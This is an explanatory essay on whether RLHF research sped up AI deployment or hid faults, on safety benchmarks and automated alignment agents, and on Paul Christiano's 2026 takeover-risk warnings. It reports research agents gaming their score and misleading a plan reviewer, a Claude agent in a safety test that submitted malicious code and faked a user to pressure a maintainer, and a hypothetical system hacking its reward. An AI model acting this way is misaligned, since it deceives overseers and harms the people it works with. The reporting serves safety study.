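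Two historical cases come close to testing who is right about the product. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though the newer model may also have had different training data. Microsoft later released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, apparently without RLHF, and it became notorious for its hostility. The critic took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

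They also disagreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers. The critic pointed out that Anthropic was the only other leading lab to have set up RLHF before ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic also recalled people defending their work on RLHF by saying that nobody else was likely to do it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would have happened anyway. Another commenter argued that the work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to arrive eventually, and that in most of science and engineering the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner.

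By that reasoning, the benefit depends on how much sooner each development came. Suppose that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year and human-level AI by two months. They would have ten extra months to study models trained this way before human-level AI arrived. Those months would help a lot if researchers could use them to develop debate or something better, but very little if such methods only start to work shortly before human-level AI arrives.

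### Did it hide problems?

A second complaint is that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid whatever looks bad to the people judging it, so the remaining faults look fine to them, and a company may stop looking for them. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the result. He also thinks that without RLHF, companies would have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes.

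Yan and Hewitt's experiment partly supports each side. Their models' written reasoning rarely showed that the models were following a wrong reward, so training did leave a fault that was hard to see. But the researchers could study the fault and make it more visible because they knew how to produce it.

Deliberately producing faults may also have drawbacks. Christiano would like researchers to build small examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a system that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer. A commenter imagined two researchers who manage this only after rewarding their system for exploring. The system then hacks the source of its reward, which is informative, but the researchers have also shown everyone that rewarding exploration makes systems more capable.

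### What the safety scores track

It is difficult to settle the matter by checking whether models have become safer, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) show in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of capability. Then they checked how closely the models' ranks on each safety test followed their ranks on capability.

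| Test (a higher score is safer) | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning people's votes against another model | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
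| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The two tests of human preference, which are closest to what RLHF optimises, therefore behave much like ordinary capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". But the more capable models were also more sycophantic.

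These correlations compare finished models, so they can't show how much RLHF changed any one of them. InstructGPT beat a model over 100 times its size because only InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions. All 26 of Ren and colleagues' models had some training of that kind, so capability can explain more of the difference between them. A test can correlate with capability and still matter for safety, since more capable systems cause fewer accidents.

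The figures make research attention harder to measure. A count of papers about aligning models with human preferences would include a lot of work that mainly makes models better at their tasks, and would be a poor measure of how many people are working on sycophancy.

### An unusual method

RLHF became famous because it improved products, so attention and deployment were almost bound to rise together in its case. Inverse reward design and assistance games are about as old and have similar aims, but nobody blames them for a race between Google and Microsoft. RLHF shows that value learning research done for safety can speed up deployment, but not how often it will. A theorem about wrong discount factors, for example, probably won't speed it up. RLHF's own effect is also hard to isolate, because language models were improving quickly for other reasons from 2017 to 2023 and nobody can observe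 those years without RLHF. Informed people can therefore credit ChatGPT to different causes.

Even this one case shows that wide attention to a method is not always enough to remove its known faults. Reward models still usually rely on the simple comparison formula, and optimising them too hard still makes the answers worse.

### When machines do the research

Research attention used to mean the working hours of trained people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can supply some of those hours. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and checked the score.

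The score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. For all ten failures, the top method also did better than the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Ren and colleagues' objection is weaker here because each comparison used the same model before and after a short period of training.

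Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, and an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

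In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the model Anthropic released.

The agents sometimes tried to exploit the proxy they were scored on. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier result, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating.

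All of this depends on having a benchmark, which new or rare failures often lack. A fault that appears once in 100 million seconds, like the one in Krueger's robot, would give the agents nothing to improve. Without a benchmark, someone has to judge which ideas are worth trying.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement. Experienced safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear and confident preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although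 both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test may underrate both the humans and the model. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had used little reasoning and no web search. But tests in other fields also found weak judgement in AI. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, and judged that the proposals fell furthest short on their chance of success. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose 415 small experiments and rank them. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but the experiments the agents ranked first were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first.

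Cheap AI labour will therefore probably add most to work on failures that researchers can already measure. Human feedback similarly drew effort towards qualities that a person can recognise in a single answer.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers it "something like a coin flip".

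He connected this risk to how developers train models. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Christiano's example was a safety test in which a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a software project and then invented a fake user to pressure the project's maintainer.

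A partial fix can still be worth having, and Christiano had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble since before he built one. When Patel (2026) interviewed him that month in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right, the 4–8 weeks that his critic's figures attribute to RLHF look like a much more serious loss than they did in 2023.

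He now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms for the time being. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), his reason is that their security is too weak to prevent theft, so if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could use its stolen methods to race ahead. He thinks fixing this would take at least several months.

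According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest. Much of that work would have no benchmark, so they would have to rely on the kind of judgement that the models in *TASTE* mostly lacked.
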